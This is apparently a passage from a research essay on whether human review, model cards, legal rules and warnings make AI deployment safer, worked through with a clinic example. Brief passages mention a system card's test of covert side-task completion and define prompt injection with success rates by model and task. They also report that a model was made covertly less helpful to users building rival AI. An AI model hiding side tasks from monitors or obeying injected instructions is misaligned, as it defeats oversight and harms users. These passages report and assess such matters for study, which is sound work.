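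Green writes about governments, but the argument also applies to the clinic. Suppose the clinic's model makes ten wrong recommendations in a day and the clinician misses three, roughly the rate for Spitzer's radiologists when they saw a single diagnosis. Seven patients are better off than they would have been with the same app and no review. But if the clinic's directors would never have launched the app without review, the promise of review is part of the reason the other three got bad advice. Whether that makes the rule harmful depends on what care the patients would have had without the app. A doctor working alone also makes mistakes, and some patients might not have seen a doctor at all.

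Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both for public review and approval. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks deployers for such evidence in its policy. The clinic could gather some by slipping known errors into the clinician's queue and counting how many she corrects, much as the researchers in Pakistan did.

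One reply to Green is that reviewers need better training. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. However, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Training may explain some of that gap, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The cadets did not seem any more willing than the public to accept good advice.

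Giving reviewers more time may make their errors smaller without making them less likely to defer to a wrong AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. In another experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. An insurer that lets a reviewer approve a refusal with one click but requires a page of writing to overturn it should expect more wrongful refusals.

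The most promising way to help reviewers catch mistakes is to show them where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and six cases, three of which included deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light and a numeric rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This method relies on other models for part of the checking, so it will fail where those models share ChatGPT's mistake.

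Explanations are less dependable. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those with no AI, and they credit the reasoning with helping doctors spot errors. Their figures give this little support, because with the reasoning, doctors matched a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases, about as often as with a single unexplained answer. The gain may have come mainly from doctors accepting correct diagnoses more often. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps.

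The best way to check a citation is against the cited case itself, and software can help. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether models could find errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that around six in ten of its flags were false alarms. A lawyer would still have to look into each flag, and might start to ignore them.

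### Oversight duties in EU law

The EU's AI Act writes some of these replies into law for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it, and they should stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

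Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whether deployers must comply yet depends on whether that delay has taken effect.

The Act's high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not claims on a home policy, so the homeowner with the burst pipe would have to rely on Anthropic's rule. Where the two articles do apply, they don't require the overseer to catch any minimum share of errors.

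## Can users act on what model cards tell them?

Reviewers catch more of a model's mistakes when something shows them where to look. A model card could tell the clinic's engineers, before they build anything, which patients and questions the model handles badly. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* with roughly that purpose. They were concerned that people were discovering a model's faults only after it had gone into use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later research showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

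The card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed was one or two pages long. In one field, the developer names the intended tasks and users, along with *out-of-scope uses*, the nearby tasks that someone might wrongly try. The researchers took this idea from warning labels on food and toys. In another field, the developer reports test results by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups, since a model can do well on women overall and still do badly on older women.

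"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photos. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles on men than on women. The card recommends the program for light uses such as finding cheerful photos, mainly for younger audiences. It rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the test photos had judged only what the faces looked like. A company making a photo app for retirement homes could retrain the program on more pictures of older men or choose another one, and it would know not to sell the app as a way to monitor residents' moods.

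### From two pages to 212

A smile detector does one thing, so its developer can list the likely users and test the program on each group. Nobody can do that for a model with uses as varied as writing code and answering medical questions. The original model card format predates such models and, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, has no dedicated place for safety tests. Developers added them later. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a May 2025 review of Anthropic's card for Claude 4, compared the original idea to a "nutrition facts" label and found that cards now dealt mostly with safety testing. It blamed competition for the lack of detail about how companies build their models.

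The cards also got longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 pages in November 2025, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The card for Claude Mythos Preview had 244 in April 2026, according to hugobowne's *Overview*, and the one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 that June. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, even a reviewer who routinely goes through these cards admitted to skipping parts of the 319-page one.

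Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is shorter, at 212 pages. (Anthropic released version 5.2 in November.) Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. According to the contents page, 27 pages cover the model's own welfare and about two cover healthcare tests.

Anthropic refers readers of the card to its usage policy for prohibited uses. On its Transparency Hub, where Anthropic (2026) summarises its cards in plainer language, the "Acceptable Uses" entry is just a link to the same policy. This is a poor substitute for the out-of-scope field. The clinic can learn from the policy what Anthropic forbids, but Anthropic may permit uses that the model is bad at, and the original card was supposed to include warnings about those uses.

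### What the clinic could use

The September card still contains many findings a deployer could act on. The table pairs some of them with steps the clinic might take.

| Finding about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | What the clinic might do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests | Write similar instructions for its own app, because the API adds none |
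| Without sources to consult, the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 did, and gives more right and more wrong answers | Have the model answer from a medical reference work |
| The model accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 | Check logins in the app, so that nobody gets a nurse's access by claiming to be one |
| Fable's filters block some harmless requests in sensitive fields | Try out ordinary patient questions before launch |
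| The quality of answers varies by language | Test the app in every language its patients use |
| The model's training data ends in June 2026 | Supply newer drug warnings separately |

Much of the rest is of no use to a clinic, even if its engineers read it carefully. Anthropic reports how well the model predicts the properties of RNA sequences, how close it comes to helping someone develop a novel weapon, how much it speeds up Anthropic's own research, and how well it can complete a side task without being detected. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that the model causes a catastrophe by misbehaving from "very low" to "low". A specialist can dispute these judgements, but the clinic can do little about them except choose a different model.

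Many of the useful findings are also comparisons with earlier Claude models. It helps to know that a model makes slightly more factual errors than its predecessor, but the clinic needs to know how often the model gets drug doses wrong.

The summaries on the Transparency Hub are better for choosing between models. One covers *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. On one benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, and 1.0% of the time against the larger Opus 5.5. Haiku's figure was 0.2% for coding but 24.4% when it operated a computer through the screen. A clinic that wanted a model to click through its booking system would have good reason to avoid Haiku, or to connect it to the system in some other way. Breaking down results like this is close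 to what Mitchell and colleagues intended, except that the breakdown is by task instead of by group of people.

### Most cards are much thinner

Few developers publish anything this thorough. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models for others to download, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections each developer had filled in.

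| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they made the model and left out where it fails. When they reported test results, they tended to give one average for the whole test, which can hide the group-specific errors that Mitchell and colleagues wanted to expose.

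Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 1.2 million on Hugging Face, covering 67% of models, with a median length of about 238 words. Audits give conflicting evidence on whether the contents have improved. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected the cards of 500 models by hand and found that 99% listed no out-of-scope uses and 96% gave no account of bias, risks and limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), however, found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards by keyword and found a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12.

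The audits sampled different models and counted different things, which probably explains much of the difference between their figures. Popular models have fuller cards, and the clinic would probably pick a popular model, so it should expect a card nearer the higher figures. A completed section may still be wrong, though. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claim and the performance others get when they deploy the same models.

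### Do cards change what deployers do?

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding detailed model cards affected downloads. One of them wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged. Weekly downloads rose by 2.2% in the first batch of 26 models, about the same as in the comparison group, and by 29% in the second batch of 16, with a plausible range of 10.6% to 47.5%.

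The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and the comparison models were tracked over the same holiday. With so few models, the difference between the batches could easily be chance.

Downloads are an odd measure of whether a card makes people safer, because a card that worked as Mitchell and colleagues hoped would discourage some people, such as the company with the retirement-home app, from downloading the model. Downloads may also rise only because a longer card makes a model look more professional.

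There seems to be no published study of whether deployers read a model's card before choosing the model, or whether the card changes what they build. Mitchell and colleagues left how people interpret and use cards to future work, and researchers have mostly studied easier questions since. In 2022 Crisan and colleagues built interactive cards, which *MetaGAI* (2026) credits with helping users understand a model's behaviour better. They tested the cards on 20 non-expert analysts, according to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). In a pilot study for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners preferred a reorganised card to the original for each of three models. The paper warns against treating this preference as proof that anyone's work improved.

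A better experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask teams to choose a model for a clinic, give half of them cards that disclose a serious weakness with children's doses, and count how many teams in each half avoid the model or work around the problem. Until someone does this, the case for relying on users to act on cards rests mostly on what a careful reader could do with them. Better presentation might lead more people to read cards carefully. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for example, proposes showing test results differently to different kinds of reader, so a clinic wouldn't have to search through the material on RNA.

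### Outside critics

Some people read model cards closely. In its June card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had made the model less effective at helping people develop rival AI models, and that users would not be able to see when this was happening. A commenter quoted the passage in *System Card*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. Two days after publication, Anthropic noted in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that its description of the safeguard was out of date. The new version of the safeguard passes such requests to an Opus model, much as Anthropic's other safeguards do. The timing doesn't prove that critics caused the change, but the card gave them the information they needed to object.

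The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used the November card to dispute one of Anthropic's main conclusions, that Mythos 5.2 fell short of a risk threshold that depends on whether AI is doubling the company's rate of AI progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28, which doesn't rule out a doubling. Mowshowitz says Anthropic acknowledged in a financial filing a day after the release that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. Stanford researchers also use system cards to score companies' openness, as in CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

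This kind of reading can protect the clinic's patients even if the clinic never opens the card, because it puts pressure on the developer to change the model or its safeguards. But it depends on the developer's candour. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and they also recommended outside audits.

### What the law requires

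California now requires some of this disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a company to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, meaning one trained with an extremely large amount of computing power. The report must cover the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and basic facts such as its languages and release date. This duty also covers frontier developers with annual revenue below $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

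According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could therefore probably comply with a few general sentences and a link to its usage policy. The law also does nothing about the least detailed cards, since hardly any models on Hugging Face are large enough for it to cover.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what deployers should receive. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This must include the model's intended tasks, its usage policy and technical instructions for integrating it. Developers need not make the documentation public. Those whose models were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Models under free and open-source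 licences are mostly exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose systemic risk under the Act. The documentation doesn't have to include test results, though a developer might struggle to explain a model's limitations without any.

The Act demands more for high-risk systems. If the clinic buys a finished diagnostic product instead of building its own app, Article 13 requires the seller to supply clear instructions for use. These must state how accurate the product is, what could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it performs on the groups of people it is meant for. The instructions resemble the model card Mitchell and colleagues proposed. For AI in medical devices, the duty begins in August 2027 at the earliest, or a year later under the Commission's proposed delay.

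Article 26 requires the clinic to follow the seller's instructions. If the seller has written that the product is unsuitable for children, a clinic that uses it on a child breaches that duty, and the seller has a written record of having warned the clinic.

Developers may sometimes care more about having a record that they warned users than about helping them. Among the 100 most downloaded models that Liang and colleagues studied, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, compared with 11.6% across all cards. A typical one stated that the model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". That sentence would help a developer show that it had warned a clinic, however a court judged the warning. A list of the conditions the model tends to miss would help the clinic much more.

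## Do people read terms and obey warnings?

Long before developers put disclaimers in model cards, researchers measured how often people read software licences and obey warnings on products, cigarette packs and web pages. The share who read or comply ranges from almost nobody to more than nine in ten, depending largely on how and when they see the message.

### Opening the terms

The best evidence on whether people read terms comes from records of ordinary online shopping. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, used data from American households that let a research company log every web page they visited. The study covered visits in January 2007 to the websites of 66 companies that offered software and posted the licence where shoppers could open it before buying. It left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at checkout, so it measures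 voluntary reading. Anyone who kept a licence open for more than a second counted as a reader.

By that generous standard, only 0.1% to 0.2% of shoppers were readers. The result was similar whether a "shopper" meant someone who had viewed two pages or someone who had begun to pay. The 2014 version of the study, by Bakos and colleagues, covered 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies and found the same rate. People say they read more. In one survey the researchers cite, 60% of students claimed to read or skim at least parts of a standard contract before agreeing to it.

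Some legal scholars argue that a few careful readers, called the *informed minority*, are enough to protect everyone. A seller that can't tell readers from other buyers has to offer them all the same terms, and if enough readers would refuse to buy because of a bad clause, the seller does better to drop it. The paper that made the argument famous gave an example in which a third of buyers were informed. Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a software company to offer one term that buyers like, maintenance and support, and found that losing every buyer who reads the terms would cost less. They think this would probably hold even if ten times as many buyers read them.

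Their estimate covers only lost sales. A reader who publicises a bad clause can put pressure on a company without being a customer, as critics of Anthropic's June system card did. So a few readers may still help everyone else, though probably more through publicity than through what they buy.

Showing people the terms doesn't mean they will read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Participants believed they were doing a "pre-launch evaluation", according to IBTimes UK. They could skip the 7,977-word privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join, and 74% did. Everyone then saw the 4,316-word terms of service, which would take an average adult at least 15 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough to read about 5% of the text. The terms allowed NameDrop to share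 data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Most participants agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses. In a later experiment with the same fictitious network, 83.4% of participants accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ".

The software shoppers were spending their own money, yet they read even less than the people testing a website for researchers, who had less reason to be careful than people signing a real contract.

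Ignoring the terms can also be sensible. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and providers of free software, which they had more reason to distrust. With well-known companies, they may have relied on reputation instead. But skipping the terms can hurt people later. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies in which clauses people had not read when they signed still harmed them once they discovered the deception.

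### Six steps from a warning to an action

People can read a warning and still not obey it. Wogalter (2002) describes the process with the *communication-human information processing model*, which Conzola and Wogalter (2001) also use to organise the research on workplace warnings. In this model, a source sends a message through a channel, such as a label, to a person, who has to notice it, pay attention long enough to take it in, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to comply, and then act.

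Suppose a tin of paint stripper carries the warning "Use in a well-ventilated area". A decorator might not notice it on the back of the tin, or might stop reading after the first few words. She might not know how much ventilation is enough. She might not believe the warning because she has used the product for years without harm. Or she might believe it but keep the window shut because it is freezing outside, or try to open it and find it stuck.

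If 80% of people got through each of these six steps, about 26% would act on the warning (0.8 multiplied by itself six times). These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it helps to find the weakest step. If only 30% noticed the label and the other five rates stayed at 80%, about 10% would comply. Rewriting the label so that every reader understood it would raise compliance only to 12%, whereas moving it to where 80% noticed it would raise compliance to 26%.

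People don't always go through the steps in order. If they already believe a product is familiar and safe, they are less likely to look for a warning.

### Effects on attention and on behaviour

A 2017 meta-analysis pooled 243 results from 66 articles on warning labels. It measured each effect as a correlation, where 0 means the label made no difference. For labels that urge people to cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes, the correlation was 0.32 for attention and 0.31 for recall, but only 0.18 for behaviour. As a rough guide, if half of all people behaved safely, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that about 59% of those who saw the label did so, compared with 41% of those who did not see it. A study that only tests whether people remember a warning will therefore tend to make it look more effective than it is.

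Labels that explain how to use a product safely did better, with a correlation of 0.39 for behaviour. This may be because their instructions, such as opening a window, are easier to follow than advice to give up smoking.

Cigarette warnings seem to change behaviour when they are strong enough. Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, combined 37 experiments with 33,613 participants and found that warnings with pictures outperformed text alone on 12 of 17 measures of effectiveness, including attracting and holding attention. Studies that followed smokers over time have linked stronger warnings to more attempts to quit and lower cigarette consumption. Those studies were not experiments, so tax rises or other anti-smoking policies could account for some of the change.

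Researchers aren't certain why the stronger warnings work, but there is evidence that they work because smokers pay more attention to them, think more about the harm, and feel more fear or disgust. The warning is also in front of smokers whenever they reach for a cigarette, whereas people usually see a contract once, when they sign up.

### Browser warnings

Web browsers provide the strongest evidence on warnings in everyday life, because they can record what people do instead of relying on self-reports. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25,405,944 warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to users who had agreed to share statistics. Each warning filled the page, and the user could either leave or click through to the site. Some warned of malware (harmful software) or phishing. Others, known as SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't verify that a connection was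 secure. This can mean that someone is intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has just set up the site incorrectly.

| Type of warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had reached much more pessimistic conclusions, partly because they tested older designs and partly because volunteers felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish their task.

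The gap between the two SSL figures exaggerates the effect of design. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also completely blocked some important sites when their connections failed the check, so its figures leave out warnings that users might have been especially likely to heed.

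A later experiment isolated the effect of design. In the summer of 2014, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues showed users of pre-release Chrome different versions of the warning (*Improving SSL Warnings*). With the old warning, 30.9% of users turned back. Simpler wording in the old layout raised this to 32.1%. The share rose to 58.3% when the same wording appeared in a new layout, which had a bright blue button for leaving and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced". When Google released the new version to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

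The researchers also wanted people to understand the warning, but largely failed. They asked survey respondents whether ignoring it while checking email might give them malware or let a hacker read the email. With the new wording, 49.2% chose the correct answer, about as many as would by guessing. Many people were therefore following the warning without understanding the danger, which is not how Wogalter's model describes a successful warning.

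This could work partly because a browser, unlike a label on a tin, stops the connection and waits, so a user who does nothing stays safe. But a user who obeys a warning without understanding it can't tell a false alarm from an attack, and the researchers didn't know how many of the warnings were real.

### Repeated warnings

People tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. Akhawe and Felt found signs of this in Chrome. The most common SSL error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through those warnings 57.4% of the time. Users also decided faster when the error was common, clicking through about half of the most common warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

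People who clicked through quickly may still have been paying attention. The most common error appears on every visit to an affected site, so regular visitors may have learned that it was harmless there. The habit is dangerous either way, because a real attack on that site could produce the same warning, and visitors could click through it just as quickly.

Several months after Chrome released its redesigned SSL warning, 61% of users were still turning back when they saw it. Most users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to it.

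Google has since tried to keep other warnings rare too. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), Chrome does not keep repeating the warning for a site that someone visits regularly, and it skips private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where an attacker would need to be on the same network. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

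Google could do this only because most page visits already used HTTPS. The share in Chrome rose from between 30% and 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% by about 2020. If Chrome had asked for permission on every insecure visit in 2015, people would have seen the prompt constantly and probably learned to dismiss it.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Some legal scholars think governments should stop relying on disclosure. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider, in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, review its use in lending, medical consent, contracts and constitutional rights. They criticize the politics behind these rules and the incentives of the companies that carry them out, but they emphasize most how little people can do with the information.

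One problem is that people encounter too many disclosures to read them all, though each might be worth reading if it were the only one. Bubb's book review *TMI?* describes a passage about someone who tries to read every disclosure she encounters in a day and struggles to get through breakfast.

Disclosure can also take the place of a better remedy. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then work out what would help. Laughery and Wogalter object to the turkey fryer's manual for much the same reason.

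Critics writing in The Regulatory Review disagree about how far to take the argument against disclosure. One scholar says it goes too far and ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. Another contributor agrees that disclosure mostly fails, but blames governments for letting companies use it as a "fig leaf" in place of real rules.

Bakos and colleagues cite a study of the Truth in Lending Act, an American law that makes lenders state the cost of a loan in a standard form. The share of families who could accurately estimate the interest rate on their loans rose from about 14% before the Act to 21% afterwards. The rule helped some people, but most borrowers still didn't know what interest rate they were paying.

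Another proposal, from *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, is to disclose much less. A company could enforce an unfavourable and unexpected term only if it appeared in a standard warning box. The company would have to leave out terms that met customers' expectations and list the rest in order of importance. NameDrop's claim on first-born children would then be at the top of a short list instead of somewhere in 4,316 words.

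Ben-Shahar and Schneider make a convincing case against long documents that people receive at sign-up. Their case is weaker against short warnings that interrupt people just before they do something risky, since most browser users turned back when they saw one.

### When warnings work

The timing of a warning makes a large difference. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which Egelman and colleagues sent fake shopping emails to 60 people. Of those who followed a link and saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 90% fell for the trick, compared with 45% of those who saw its active warning, which interrupted them, and 0% of those who saw Firefox's active warning. Chrome's old "Not Secure" label had a similar weakness to the passive warning, because it appeared only after the browser had connected and exposed the user's data.

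Specific warnings also tend to work better, as long as the important details are easy to see. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis of 24 e-cigarette studies, in which warnings about particular health harms were generally more effective than warnings about addiction. Details behind a link help very little because users rarely open them. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the study opened "Technical Details".

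The warning should also recommend something people can easily do. Felt and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to follow the instruction "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated area". A warning can also only help people who want to avoid the harm.

A usage policy that someone accepts at sign-up meets few of these conditions. It is long, and users see it before they have any particular risk in mind. The clinic's own app could do better by interrupting the clinician only when she is about to approve a dose above the recommended maximum, showing her the limit, and making it easiest to correct the dose. If the warning appeared on every message, she would probably learn to click through it.

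## Do warnings on chatbots change what users do?

Chatbots carry four kinds of warning. A *standing notice*, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", stays on the screen whatever the user asks. A *disclaimer*, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor, appears inside an answer. An *uncertainty statement* expresses doubt about one claim, such as a drug dose. A *reminder* tells users that they are talking to a machine.

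A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes helps only if most of the answers it leads people to reject are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and she believes them all. If a warning makes her reject a fifth of each kind, she avoids 2 mistakes but also rejects 18 right answers. Researchers therefore need to measure how a warning affects people's use of both right and wrong answers, and many don't.

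### Notices that never change

OpenAI's consumer terms tell users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" and forbid them from using output about a person to make medical, legal or other important decisions about that person. Hardly anyone reads terms, so most users will learn about the risk of mistakes from the notice on the chat screen, if at all.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested that notice on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses, and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when they saw a prominent notice and 15.3% of the time when they saw none.

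This is weaker evidence against notices than the paper's title suggests. The students mostly ignored the advice anyway, so the notice could do little to reduce their reliance on it. The results are also compatible with the notice having halved or doubled the odds of switching. Because the researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad.

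*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people respond to AI mistakes and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it but didn't check.

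### Disclaimers inside answers

Models now include far fewer medical disclaimers than they used to. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times in early 2025. They based the questions on patients' online searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

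The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of its disclaimers were in answers about mental health, 80.7% of which had one. Although disclaimers were at their most common that year, they appeared in only 0.3% of the model's answers about medication safety, where a mistake can be dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Telling a patient to see a doctor did not count. They also used the API, so people using the companies' own apps may have seen something different.

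The researchers ran a similar test with 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photos, and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers and about 26% of its answers on the other images, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. That is still a large decline, but it varied by company. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models.

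Whether patients lost anything depends on whether disclaimers work. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports one of the few trials that measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. In it, 400 people answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer after the advice, reminding them to verify it. Others saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red, or an argument that left out the final answer so that they had to work it out. The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

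| Form of the advice | Switched to wrong advice | Switched to right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| With the final answer left out | 37% | 58% |

Only the disclaimer clearly improved people's judgement, measured as the ratio of right advice taken to wrong advice taken. It did not make people reject right advice. They took slightly more of it, though that rise could be chance. Highlighting cut reliance on wrong advice by 18 points and on right advice by 14, so people mostly trusted the model less, whether it was right or wrong.

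The disclaimer worked less well on a second task, in which people guessed how many beans were in a jar. With it, the share of people who moved most of the way towards a bad estimate fell from 61% to 53%, but the share who moved that far towards a good estimate also fell, from 80% to 74%. Either drop could have been due to chance.

These were also favourable conditions for a disclaimer. Participants had already thought about each question, could earn a bonus for correct answers, and saw the message only four times. Bo and colleagues expect that people who use a chatbot for longer may learn to ignore the disclaimer, as with other repeated warnings.

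### When the model says it isn't sure

An uncertainty statement can be limited to answers where there is some reason for doubt, so users need not learn to ignore it. Its wording can also greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In experiments reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 92% for "I'm completely sure it's".

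One experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed tested such wording in an AI search engine. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Most also saw the search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. When an answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", acceptance of wrong answers fell from 56% to 48%, and acceptance of right ones fell from 92% to 89%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" reduced acceptance more, from 67% to 52% for wrong answers and from 95% to 83% for right ones.

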